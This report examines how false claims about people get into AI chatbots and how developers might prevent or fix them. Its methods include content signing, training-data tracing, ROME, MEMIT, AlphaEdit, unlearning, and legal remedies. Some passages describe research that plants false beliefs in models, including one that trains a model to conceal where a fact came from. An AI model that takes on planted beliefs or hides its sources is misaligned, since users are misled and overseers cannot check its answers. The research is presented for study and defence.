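Precision would be much lower in ordinary use, where most answers are harmless. If half of the test answers were harmful, the figures imply that the screen wrongly flagged about 21 per cent of the harmless ones. At that rate, among 1,000 answers of which ten were harmful, it would flag about nine harmful answers and 209 harmless ones.

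Most private people have no entry in any such database, so a developer has to decide what the screen does when it finds no match. Blocking all unmatched claims would also block true ones, and allowing them all would give these people no protection. The software could instead label the claims as unconfirmed, which is more honest but leaves the user to decide whether to believe them. The medical results are weak evidence of how well any of this would work for people, because relations between drugs and diseases change more slowly than facts such as where someone works.

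Even a famous person's entry has gaps. A living person's entry has no date of death, so the story that Donald Trump had died of rabies would not contradict that field. The software would have to detect that the story conflicts with his listing as president.

The method is suited to catching false claims that strangers make about well-documented people. It can catch a false byline only if the database lists the person's employers, and it can't catch most invented quotations, because databases seldom record what people have said. When two people share a name, it may make an error look more credible. If the software looked up "MacIsaac" and found the other man's entry, it would wrongly confirm the conviction.

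### How a signed page works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft co-founded, publishes a standard for signed statements of origin. It calls them Content Credentials. C2PA (2025) describes how software makes one:

1. It computes a cryptographic hash of the content.
2. It writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the content. Two are compulsory, the hash and a list of actions such as "created" or "edited".
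3. It lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a private key that only the signer should have.
4. It attaches a certificate, in which a recognised authority vouches for the signer's key, and preferably a time stamp from an independent service.

A reader's software then recomputes the hash, uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature, and looks for the authority on a trust list. If someone has altered a word of the text, the hash no longer matches. A forger without the private key cannot sign a new claim in the publisher's name.

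The signer of a C2PA credential is usually a product, not a person. Since version 2.0 of the specification (January 2024), C2PA's own trust list has covered certificates for hardware and software. An ordinary credential can therefore show which program produced a file, but not who wrote it.

For human authors and organisations, C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* points to a separate standard from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG). Under that standard, an intermediary can vouch that an author controls a website or social media account, has shown official identification, or belongs to an organisation. Readers must then decide whether to trust the intermediary. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion* explains that a valid signature proves only that the signer controls an identifier, and that anyone can create some types of identifier.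 The initiative's software therefore accepts only intermediaries on an explicit list.

### Signing text

Developers designed these credentials mainly for pictures, sound and video. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes support for text as limited to formats that can hold credentials, including Office documents and PDFs. C2PA had added a way to put a credential into plain text only a month before the report, in version 2.3 of its specification.

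That method writes the signed record as a string of invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has 256 "variation selectors", which normally set the form of the character before them. A byte also has 256 possible values, so each selector can stand for one byte. When someone copies and pastes the text, the record goes with it. To compute the hash, the software removes the invisible characters and converts the remaining text to a standard form, since copying can change how a computer stores accented letters. According to the documentation of *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a library that implements the method, the specification recommends the method only where nothing else is feasible.

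In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a paper for Unicode's technical committee, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that C2PA's method breaks the rules for the invisible characters it uses. Unicode has already abandoned several schemes that hid information this way, and the committee's advisers warn that such schemes can disrupt searching and display. Constable and Hadley accept that C2PA's design is unlikely to do so.

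For web pages, the software described in *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* puts the record, or a link to it, in the page's code. Extracting text for training discards the record along with other parts of the page, and the remaining text would no longer match the hash. A developer would therefore have to check the signature before extraction and store the result with the text. This is possible with Common Crawl, which keeps the raw code, but the Olmo team describes no such step.

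Adoption is at an early stage. In October 2026 the British government announced that it was trialling the technology on some of its content (Government Communications, *Content Credentials*). There seem to be no figures for how many news articles carry a signature.

### What a signature leaves open

Credentials show that the record of a file's origin is intact and that its signer is on a trust list. C2PA states that they do not establish whether the information in that record is true. Young and colleagues similarly argue that the content itself deserves as much trust as the reader places in the signer.

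ArchZine could have signed its articles, and the signature would have correctly shown that ArchZine published them, with Kayser-Bril's name in the signed text. *Science* could have signed the article that carried Williams's name, because its editors believed she had written it. A signature on Berawang News would prove that the site published the quotation from Emily Bell, but not that she said it. Signatures would not have helped Ashley MacIsaac either, because the articles about the other man were genuine.

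Signing works against people who imitate a publisher. The forged Digi24 report could not have carried a valid Digi24 signature. But a missing signature is suspicious only if the real outlet signs everything and the reader's software has a record of this. Otherwise, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes, a missing credential leaves the origin unresolved. Old articles, and pages from small newspapers that do not sign, would look no different from forgeries.

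The standard also has technical weaknesses. If someone steals a publisher's key, the authority can revoke the certificate, but this works only if programs check for revocation. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a formal analysis of the specification, found that the check is optional and that some conforming programs accept certificates known to be compromised. It also found that an attacker can replace a time stamp undetected. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes attacks in which someone replaces a file's record with one that contains different statements.

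Signatures can also expose people who need to stay anonymous. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) recounts a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A film-maker gives her name, email address and country when she installs editing software that adds credentials. If she later sends footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters, the file might identify her. If a search engine ranked unsigned pages lower, people who avoided signatures for their safety would have pages that were harder to find.

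Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to mark the text their systems generate so that software can detect it. Such a watermark, a pattern hidden in the text, could show that a chatbot wrote ArchZine's horoscopes, but not whose name belonged on them. Young and colleagues add that paraphrasing can defeat every method for watermarking text, and that detection works less well on short passages.

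### Identity records

People who share a name are easier to tell apart if each has a unique number. ORCID, a register of researchers, gives each one a 16-digit identifier, and Wikidata, a public database that supports Wikipedia, numbers every entity it describes. If a page included the number, software could identify which John Smith the page was about. Of the defences here, this one deals most directly with namesakes, but its reliability depends on who can change the record.

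| Record | Who can alter it | How a false entry could get in |
|---|---|---|
| ORCID | The person who registered it, and organisations that person authorises | A stranger registers under someone else's name |
| Wikidata | Almost anyone, though other editors can reverse a change | An editor cites an impostor page as the source |
| Verified domain | Whoever controls the domain's registration | The registration lapses and a stranger buys it |

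An ORCID entry is stronger evidence when the researcher's employer added it than when the researcher did. Wikidata keeps a public history of changes, which lets an investigator trace a false edit afterwards but doesn't stop a crawler from copying it first. A domain's owner usually verifies it by placing a code from the verifier in the domain's settings. This proves control only on the day of the check, and the domain may later change owners.

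A two-way link is harder to fake than a one-way link. ArchZine's profile of Kayser-Bril linked to his real Instagram account, which anybody can do. If software had required the account, or his page at AlgorithmWatch, to link back to ArchZine, the profile would have failed the check. The social network Mastodon already verifies the websites on its users' profiles this way. The check takes little effort and could catch many impostor bylines, but it relies on people keeping their own page up to date, and it would reject genuine freelance work that the writer forgot to list.

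These records would not catch an invented quotation, because the person quoted exists and the number would be correct. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how often any of them would prevent a false answer about a person.

### Choosing sources for an answer

Search software can rank pages by their publishers' track records before the model reads them. This may work better than leaving the choice to the model, since the models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested barely distinguished reliable sites from unreliable ones. Ranking could push down a site such as WKNA49, which carried the rabies story, but it would not have caught the false byline in *Science*. It would also put new and local publishers at a disadvantage, and the only true page about a private person may be on the website of a small employer or a village sports club.

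A simpler method is a list that pairs each organisation with its official domain. The software checks addresses against the list before it recommends a shop or a login page. With such a list, Perplexity could have placed Wells Fargo's own site above the free page that imitated it.

The difficulty is keeping the list current. After Russell & Bromley lost its website, a useful list would have had to state that no official shop existed, because a blank entry would not have ruled out the clones. Podqi found that roughly one answer in twenty recommended a risky site. That rate could serve as a baseline for testing such a list, but no company seems to have published a comparison.

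A page at an official address can still be false. Thomas Germain published his hot-dog ranking on his own website, so a domain check would have confirmed that the page was his.

### When copies look like confirmation

A chatbot could also repeat a claim only if several independent pages support it. Suppose each page has a one in five chance of being wrong. If five pages reached their conclusions separately, the chance that all of them are wrong is

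0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032

or about one in 3,000. If four of them copied the fifth, the chance is still one in five. The calculation depends on the number of origins, while search results show only the number of pages.

This happened to Kayser-Bril without anyone planning it. Software that counted websites would have found three linking him to the magazine (ArchZine itself, Google News and Muck Rack), but all three relied on ArchZine's own byline.

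Near-duplicate detection, which developers already use on training data, can group pages with almost the same wording. It would catch content farms that repost an article, but not a network that uses a language model to reword each copy. A better check would follow each page's links and credits back and count only the sources where they end. This takes extra searches and fails when a page does not name its source. Dates could show which page came first, but site owners can put any date on a page.

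The rule would work best against invented quotations and strangers' false claims, which often start on one site. It would fail in MacIsaac's case, because two newspapers that separately reported the other man's conviction would count as confirmation. It would also suppress true statements about people mentioned on only one reliable page. To limit this, a chatbot could still answer and name the single page it relied on.

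### Tracing an answer to training text

When a model repeats a claim without searching the web, a developer can look for the source in the model's training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the Allen Institute's open models. For OLMo 2 32B, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

The tool first finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data. To make this fast, the researchers sorted every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it. A program can then find a phrase among the 4.6 trillion entries in about 40 comparisons, because each comparison halves the part left to search.

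Many matches are common phrases that reveal nothing. The tool therefore scores each stretch by

P(stretch) = P(token 1) × P(token 2) × … × P(last token)

where each probability is the token's share of the training data. It keeps the stretches with the lowest scores, which are long or contain rare words, up to a number equal to 5 per cent of the answer's tokens. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average in the researchers' test, that is 23 stretches. The tool then retrieves up to ten documents for each and puts those most similar to the question and answer first. An unusual surname beside "ArchZine" would score very low, so this method suits obscure people well.

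Across 98 conversations, a trace took an average of 4.46 seconds on a single machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage. That is a small expense for a company that trains such models. GPT-4o rated the documents' relevance from 0 to 3. The first document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50, so many matches were only partly relevant.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer or as evidence that the answer is true. The model may have learned the claim from another page that words it differently. Older methods come closer to testing cause because they estimate each document's influence from its effect on the model's weights, but they need too much computation to use on trillions of tokens.

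A failed search is also weak evidence that the model did not learn a claim from a particular page. The answer "He writes for ArchZine" would not match a page that says "Kayser-Bril, ArchZine staff", even if the model had learned the claim there. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured a similar problem in computer code with renamed variables. It scored methods by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the true source in the results. OLMoTrace scored higher than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens, but 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points lower on snippets longer than 15 tokens. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many documents shared. If a developer has rewritten web pages before training, a trace may lead only to the rewritten text, which may not mention the original site.

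Within these limits, a trace can help with all four kinds of contamination because it gives an investigator pages to read. For most documents from the pretraining data, the tool also shows the original web address, and the developer could remove a bad page before the next training run.

OpenAI or Google could run the same search on their own data, since the method works for any model whose operator has the full training text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that opening such a tool to the public would make personal information in the training data easier to find.

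## Correcting a model that has already learned the error

Removing an ArchZine article from the training data protects the next model but does nothing for models already in use. Suppose one of those models learned in pretraining that Nicolas Kayser-Bril works for ArchZine, and he asks the developer to fix it. The developer has five options:

- put the correct fact in the model's input, as an instruction or as a page that the search software fetches;
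- edit the weights that link his name to the magazine;
- train the model to stop producing the claim, which researchers call unlearning;
- train the model further on documents that name his real employer;
- remove the false pages and train a new model from scratch.

Retraining the model from scratch without the false pages is the most thorough correction if the developer finds all of them, but nobody would retrain a large model for one complaint. Developers train new models regularly, so deleting the pages before the next run takes little extra work. Until then, any correction has to be made to the existing model.

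### A correction in the input

In a small pilot, Tian and Rizoiu had a small Qwen model play their city-guessing game after they had trained it on false capitals and then on true ones. Its answers led to the right city in 43 of 55 games. This rose to all 55 when the prompt stated the true capital, but only to 44 when the prompt stated an irrelevant fact. Models without this training history also improved when the prompt gave the answer, so the method does not depend on how the model came to be wrong.

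This method doesn't change the model's weights, so the error returns whenever the correction is missing. The software would have to recognise that a question concerns Kayser-Bril and add the note about him. It could easily miss a question about who writes for ArchZine, and if the person had a common name, it might add the note to questions about someone else with that name.

### How ROME rewrites one fact

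Knowledge editing changes the weights directly. The best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), comes from the same paper by Meng and colleagues that traced the recall of facts to feed-forward blocks in the middle layers. Each block ends in a matrix W, a grid of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another. Meng and colleagues treat it as a lookup table:

W k = v

The key k is the list that enters the matrix and represents the name. The value v is the list that comes out and represents what the model recalls about that name. To correct Kayser-Bril's employer, ROME would take three steps:

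1. Find his key, k\*. The program feeds the model about 50 short random texts that end in his name, records what enters W at the last token, and averages the results.
2. Find the value the model should recall, v\*. Without changing any weights yet, the program adjusts the block's output until the model completes "Nicolas Kayser-Bril works for" with "AlgorithmWatch". It also penalises any change in how the model completes "Nicolas Kayser-Bril is a", so that he remains a journalist.
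3. Change W so that k\* produces v\*.

Many different matrices would satisfy the last step. ROME picks the one that disturbs the other stored keys least. If Ŵ is the new matrix and k₁, k₂ and so on are the other keys, it minimises

‖Ŵk₁ − Wk₁‖² + ‖Ŵk₂ − Wk₂‖² + …

on condition that Ŵk\* = v\*. Each term is the squared change in what the model recalls for one other key. The solution is

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

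Here v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the value the developer wants and the value the matrix currently gives. C is the sum of kᵢkᵢᵀ over the other keys, so it shows which directions are most common among them. C⁻¹ is its inverse, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Nobody has a list of all the keys in a model, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text. The change is "rank one" because it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

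When the new matrix multiplies k\*, the gap closes completely and the result is v\*. For any other key k, the output moves by a share of the same gap:

share = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Suppose each key has only two numbers and the old keys mostly use the first, so C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If k\* is (1, 1), then C⁻¹k\* is (0.01, 1). A typical old key, (1, 0), receives 0.01 / 1.01 of the change, or about 1 per cent. Without C in the formula, that key would receive 50 per cent.

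The edit applies in full to any key identical to k\*. ROME computes the key from the name alone, placed after random text, so two people called John Smith have practically the same key. Correcting the model's output about one man's employer would probably change its output about the other's as well.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false facts, inserted one at a time. The edited models gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100 per cent of cases, and in 96.4 per cent when the researchers reworded the prompt. For similar subjects whose facts should not have changed, the correct answer still had the higher probability in 75.4 per cent of cases, down slightly from 78.1 per cent before editing. But the models also generated false details to fit the new fact. After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that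 he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. A model edited to name Kayser-Bril's real employer might similarly generate fictitious colleagues for him there.

### Many corrections

ROME edits one fact at a time, and a large company might receive thousands of requests. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to handle many facts together. Their version, MEMIT, changes a matrix by

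Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains the keys of all the facts to be edited, side by side, and R contains the gap for each one. C₀ plays the same role as C in ROME but includes a factor that sets how strongly to protect the old facts. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME forces the new fact to fit exactly, whereas MEMIT allows small errors so that it can balance many new facts against the old ones.

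MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it uses layers 3 to 8, and each layer makes about a sixth of the change. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J answered 96.7 per cent of the edited questions correctly, and 89.7 per cent when the researchers reworded them. With ROME, which applied the edits one after another, it answered 21 per cent of the edited questions correctly, and its accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27 to 0.9 per cent.

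Complaints arrive over time, though, rather than in one batch. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time. The model got steadily worse at recalling neighbouring facts and lost some of the earlier edits, although it lost almost three times as many with ROME.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent this damage by restricting where an edit can act. In the two-number example, suppose that every key worth protecting has a zero in second place. AlphaEdit would let the change respond only to the second number, so the output for those keys would stay exactly the same. Real keys have thousands of numbers. Fang and colleagues collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, find the directions that these keys hardly use, and build a matrix P that removes everything else from the edit. If K₀ contains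 the protected keys, then PK₀ is practically zero and

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

Because the edit can no longer affect the protected facts, the method can concentrate on fitting the new ones. It also penalises changes to facts it edited earlier. The table shows the results, in percentages, for Llama 3 8B after 2,000 edits.

| | Prefers the new answer | Prefers it when reworded | Neighbouring facts unchanged |
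|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

AlphaEdit did best, but the score for neighbouring facts still fell by more than 20 points. AlphaEdit's guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and a sample of Wikipedia facts is unlikely to include many private people. Facts about them are therefore the least protected when a developer edits a fact about someone else.

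The protection also weakens as edits accumulate. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main results at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. At 5,000 edits, all four models preferred the new answer only 48 to 49 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. GPT-J was back at 97.8 per cent by 10,000 edits, which the researchers could not explain. Llama 3 8B's score on a general-knowledge test fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1, and the model became worse at judging which requests to refuse.

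AlphaEdit barely worked on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, probably because their layers are built differently. Suresh and Hariharan also found that edited models often wrote incoherent text even when their scores were high. They could not tell whether the edits or a fault in the published software caused this. The main scores only compare the probabilities of two answers, so they do not measure whether the text is coherent.

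A company could avoid some of this by returning to the original weights each time and applying all its corrections in one batch. It would still have to recompute the edits for every new model.

### What should change with an employer

Correcting the model means getting it to answer "Where does Kayser-Bril work?" correctly and to update other facts that depend on his employer, without changing the many more facts that are unrelated.

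| Should change | Should stay the same |
|---|---|
| The country of his employer, which is no longer Bulgaria | His nationality and languages |
| His work email address | His profession and earlier jobs |
| ArchZine's list of writers, which should lose his name | Who owns ArchZine |
| AlgorithmWatch's staff, which should include him | The other people who work there |
| Whether he has a conflict of interest in reporting on content farms | What he has written about them |

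Researchers call an edit's influence on other facts its ripple effects. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) distinguishes wanted from unwanted ones. When an edit changes an athlete's team, facts that depend on the team should change too, but the athlete's nationality should not. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) notes that an edit can also damage facts about apparently unrelated subjects, because the model represents them in similar ways.

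A benchmark called RippleEdits tests for several of these effects. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives an example about the musician Prince. If a developer changes who the model says his sibling is, the model should also give the new sibling's profession, but it should still name the same mother for Prince. *SUIT* (2025) reports scores for AlphaEdit and MEMIT after 100 single edits to facts about well-known entities. The questions in the table adapt the tests to Kayser-Bril, but the percentages come from the benchmark's own questions.

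| What the test checks | Equivalent question | AlphaEdit | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A logical consequence | Is he on ArchZine's staff? | 21.0 | 18.8 |
| A fact about the new employer | In which country is his employer based? | 48.2 | 25.6 |
| A description instead of the name | Who employs the author of *An AI slop farm stole my identity*? | 0 | 0 |
| Another form of the name | Who employs N. Kayser-Bril? | 100 | 13.1 |
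| A fact that should not change | What is his nationality? | 59.7 | 22.0 |

A score of exactly 0 or 100 may mean that few questions tested that point. Even so, the pattern makes sense because these methods attach the new value to the key for a name, and a description of the same person produces a different key.

Edits fail on reversed questions for the same reason. Meng and colleagues note that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so a developer has to edit both. If a developer edits Kayser-Bril's key and a user then asks which journalists write for ArchZine, the model starts from the magazine's key and may still list him. The developer could edit that key too, but would then have to decide which writers the model should list for the magazine.

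Benchmarks of this kind also miss some damage because, as *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) observes, they check only facts that researchers chose in advance as related to the edit. If correcting Kayser-Bril's employer also changed the birthplace the model gives for an unrelated chemist, these benchmarks would not detect it.

### Problems with the idea of an edit

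*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve open problems, several of which matter for complaints. One is that an edit needs a new fact to replace the false one. "Kayser-Bril does not work at ArchZine" is compatible with many different facts and doesn't determine which of them the model should adopt. Kayser-Bril can name his real employer, but someone a model falsely calls a criminal can only say that the claim is untrue.

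An edit request also contains no source and no measure of how strong the evidence is. A developer may want the model to accept every correction from a trusted team but resist a user who insists on something false. Hase and colleagues add that a model trained on text by many authors may imitate different speakers in different contexts instead of having one set of beliefs. If so, an edit might change what the model says in one context but not in another.

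To measure how far edits fall short, they built an artificial world from Wikidata in which some facts make others more likely, as a person's place of education affects their probable occupation. They trained a small model with 83 million parameters on sentences about this world. They also fitted a Bayesian model, which works out how probable each fact should be given the evidence. For a simple fact, it counts sentences:

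P(answer) = (1 + sentences that give this answer) / (number of possible answers + all sentences about the fact)

If the private person with four true pages about their employer and ten false ones could have only two possible employers, the true one gets a probability of 5/16, or 31 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, the correction would have to count as much as 204 extra true pages, because (5 + 204) / (16 + 204) = 0.95. Most editing benchmarks treat the new fact as certain.

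Hase and colleagues then edited their language model through fine-tuning limited to rank-one changes. The model learned the edited fact every time, but it correctly answered only 1 per cent of related questions whose answers should have changed as a result. For example, changing where a woman had studied should have made "politician" her most likely occupation, but the model did not adopt that answer. A larger model or another editing method might do better, but the result is consistent with the low RippleEdits scores, which come from different methods.

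### Prompts, edits and documents compared

Slocum and colleagues used the 24 false claims they planted to compare three of the options on Llama 3.3 70B: prompting, editing and synthetic document fine-tuning. For each claim, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts (text that the developer places before the user's message) and kept the one that worked best. They used AlphaEdit for the editing.

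| | Prompt | AlphaEdit | Document training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect tasks and reasoning | Mostly used the claim | Seldom used it | Mostly used it |
| Warnings and debate | Often gave it up | Did poorly | Mostly kept it, except for absurd claims |

AlphaEdit performed poorly throughout, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. It is designed for facts with a short subject and a short object, such as France and Paris. Slocum and colleagues wanted to plant whole stories, so they split each one into single-sentence edits. Some sentences fit this format poorly, such as one about the narrow margin by which an amendment passed in Kansas. When they included enough context to make a sentence clear, the key represented the context as well as the subject, but without that context the model could not connect the edits into one story. Writing many more versions of each sentence did not reliably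 help.

AlphaEdit would probably do better on Kayser-Bril's job than on the Kansas vote, because an employer is closer to the kind of fact it is designed to edit. The edited model might well answer the direct question correctly but still get the question about a conflict of interest wrong.

The small size of the change to the weights does not seem to be the main problem. When Slocum and colleagues limited document training to rank-one changes, it worked much worse than usual after one pass through the 40,000 documents, but it planted strong beliefs after ten. The documents add variety by mentioning the claim in many situations and spelling out its consequences.

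Prompts worked well until someone challenged them, and then the model often returned to what it had learned in pretraining. This is a serious weakness in a correction, because the model learned the error in pretraining. A user who confidently repeats the false claim could get the chatbot to accept it again. Adding a prompt to a model that had already learned the claim from documents did not reliably improve the results, and it made them worse for absurd claims.

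Generating the 40,000 documents cost between $16 and $80 per claim, depending on the model that wrote them. A company could easily afford that for one complaint, but training on the documents also takes computing time, and each correction risks side effects. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained this way on a single false fact became worse at distinguishing real entities, such as places, from invented ones. A correction would use true documents, which might do less harm, but Sutradhar and Roger did not test that.

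### One model for many corrections

Sutradhar and Roger looked for a way to make a prompt as effective as document training. In a November 2026 study, they trained one model to believe whatever fact appears in a marked field of its system prompt. During fine-tuning, each document followed a field stating the fact it supported, and the model learned to predict the document but not the field. The main version used about 500,000 documents on 1,025 facts, plus ordinary conversations to keep the model from mentioning the field when it is irrelevant.

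The researchers then put new false facts in the field. On questions about consequences and on rough estimates, the model acted on most kinds of fact nearly as often as models trained on documents about that one fact. In practical tasks such as fixing code, it cited the prompt much more often. On simple questions, it used the fact without citing the prompt in 65 per cent of answers after training on 100 facts, and this share kept rising as the number of training facts grew.

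The beliefs were still weaker under pressure. In one test, when the user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative sources contradicted it, the model changed its answer more often than models trained on the single fact did. The researchers also looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in the model's internal activity and found that it treated a false fact in the field much like a true one.

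In principle, a company could use such a model to apply a correction immediately, without a new round of training for each complaint. Sutradhar and Roger intend the method for safety research, not for products. In a public chatbot, anyone able to write to the field could plant a falsehood as easily as a correction. The researchers also trained the model further, rewarding it for not mentioning where the fact came from. For a disputed claim about a real person, an answer that names its source would serve users better.

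### Restoring a true fact

Nearly all of these experiments planted false facts in models that had learned the true ones, whereas resolving a complaint means replacing a false fact the model has learned with the true one. Hase and colleagues criticise editing research for focusing on planting falsehoods, and cite their own earlier finding that this is easier than correcting a model's mistakes. This may be because models make mistakes mainly on hard or obscure questions, where they have learned little else that supports the right answer.

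There is some evidence that editing can correct a model's wrong answers. Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 true facts into GPT-J, which had answered only 26.4 per cent of the questions about them correctly beforehand. But a model that hasn't learned an answer differs from one that has learned a wrong answer from many pages.

Tian and Rizoiu came closer to a real correction. They trained three small Qwen models on 1,000 false and 465 true statements about each country's capital, and then on true statements alone. After 512 updates, the models preferred the true capital in all 165 comparisons. Models given other geography statements in the second stage did so in only 9. The corrected models still preferred the true capital in 163 comparisons after 2,048 updates.

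The repaired models were worse at using the facts than at stating them. In the guessing game, their answers led to the wrong city in 143 of 825 games. Only 31 of those wrong cities were the planted false capital, so the models had mostly dropped the false claim but were still not fully reliable.

Correct answers about capitals are also unusually easy to restore, because far more pretraining pages support them than name a private person's employer. For a private person, further training on true documents still looks more promising than model editing, but it is not known how many documents that would take.

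Researchers could compare correction methods by adding false employers for a few hundred invented people to a model's pretraining data, then applying each method to a different group of those people. They would need to ask the model direct, reversed and indirect questions about them, and also check its answers about people with similar names.

### Unlearning a person or a claim

Unlearning tries to remove information without putting anything in its place, so it could help people who have no correct fact to offer instead. The simplest method reverses ordinary training. The developer collects the text to be forgotten and changes the weights to make the model worse at predicting it:

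new weights = old weights + step size × gradient of the penalty

Ordinary training subtracts the gradient of the loss when it updates a model's weights, whereas unlearning by gradient ascent adds it to make the unwanted answers less likely. According to *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026), later methods train the model to disprefer those answers.

The standard test, TOFU, uses 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) describes how researchers make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and then check whether it still answers questions about the others, about real authors and about the world. Kayser-Bril, by contrast, would want the model to forget one false job and remember the rest of his career. If it forgot him completely, he would be in a data void again, and the model might invent something else about him.

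Choosing the text to unlearn is also difficult, because a developer may not know which pages the model learned the claim from. RWKU, a benchmark of real entities, gives the unlearning method only the model and an entity's name. The model then writes texts about that entity, and the method uses them as the material to forget. For a false claim, the developer could use only the generated texts that repeat it.

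*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that after unlearning, a model could seem to have forgotten a fact in one language but still reveal it in another. A developer who tested a correction for Kayser-Bril only in English could miss the same error in French or German. The study focused on one unlearning method and on invented authors whose details the model had learned in fine-tuning, so the results may not apply to facts about real people learned in pretraining.

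*What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for models that handle both pictures and text. It tests whether a model can recover a person's details from other evidence, such as a photograph or facts about people connected to them. A good score shows only that the benchmark's questions did not bring the information out, so it may still be in the weights. Text models have the same problem. If a model lost the claim that Kayser-Bril worked for ArchZine but kept the email address at the magazine's domain, it could infer the false employer again.

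Unlearning also doesn't suit every error. The articles about the other man named MacIsaac were true, so making a model forget his conviction would remove a correct fact. In Arve Hjalmar Holmen's case, the model appears to have invented the murders, so there may have been no stored claim to remove. A developer could still train it to decline such questions, but that would change how it behaves when it lacks information without changing what it has learned.

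### Corrections after real complaints

The editing studies measured success on benchmark facts, not on complaints from the people concerned. In the Kayser-Bril and Holmen cases, the known changes came through search, which does not alter a model's weights.

When a chatbot's answer improves, the person who complained usually can't see what the company did. It may have edited the model, replaced it with a newer one, added an instruction or changed the search results. Asking again with search switched off would help to rule out a change in the search results. The person could then reverse the question, ask it in another language, or describe themselves without giving their name. If the error comes back in any of these answers, the company has corrected one answer and left the claim in the model.

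## What the people and organisations affected can demand

In January 2023 a website called The Enlightened Mindset published an article about whether a robot had played Hagrid in the Harry Potter films. The article quoted Reuben Binns, whom it described as a professor of artificial intelligence at Cambridge, on why robots can't convey emotion as well as actors. Binns is a professor at Oxford, and he never said it. In *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, Binns and the law professor Lilian Edwards (2024) use the quotation as a test case to examine what he could demand from the website and from OpenAI. They assume, without proof, that ChatGPT invented the quotation.

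Someone in his position can also ask the search engines that list the page for help. Each of these requests solves only part of the problem.

| Who acts | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The website | It deletes or corrects the page | Copies elsewhere, and models already trained on the page |
| The search engine | It stops listing the page | The page itself, and other search engines' results |
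| The AI company, with a filter | Its chatbot stops giving the answer | The page, the model's weights and other companies' chatbots |
| The AI company, by changing the model | The model stops making the claim | The page, which a search or a later model could pick up |

### The website and the search engine

Under English law, anyone who publishes a libel (a damaging false statement in writing) is liable for it, and in principle so is anyone who repeats it. But Futurism found no contact details on The Enlightened Mindset, and Binns and Edwards expect the owner to be hard to identify, probably abroad and possibly without assets. Claimants in England must also show serious harm to their reputation. That would be difficult for Binns, because the quotation is harmless and he told Futurism that he more or less agreed with it. His best argument would be that appearing on such a site made him look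 bad.

Data protection law is a better option for him because it covers inaccurate information about a living person even if the information does no damage. He would still need the site to respond, and ArchZine acted on Kayser-Bril's complaint only after hearing from lawyers.

People in the European Union can also ask a search engine to stop listing a page about them, under what is often called the right to be forgotten. Google processed around 3 million such requests in the first five years. The search engine normally removes the page only from results for the person's name, and each search company decides separately. Google appeared to have acted against The Enlightened Mindset by the time Futurism wrote about it, but Bing still listed the site among the first few results for "Hagrid robot", so a chatbot that searched through Bing could have found the quotation.

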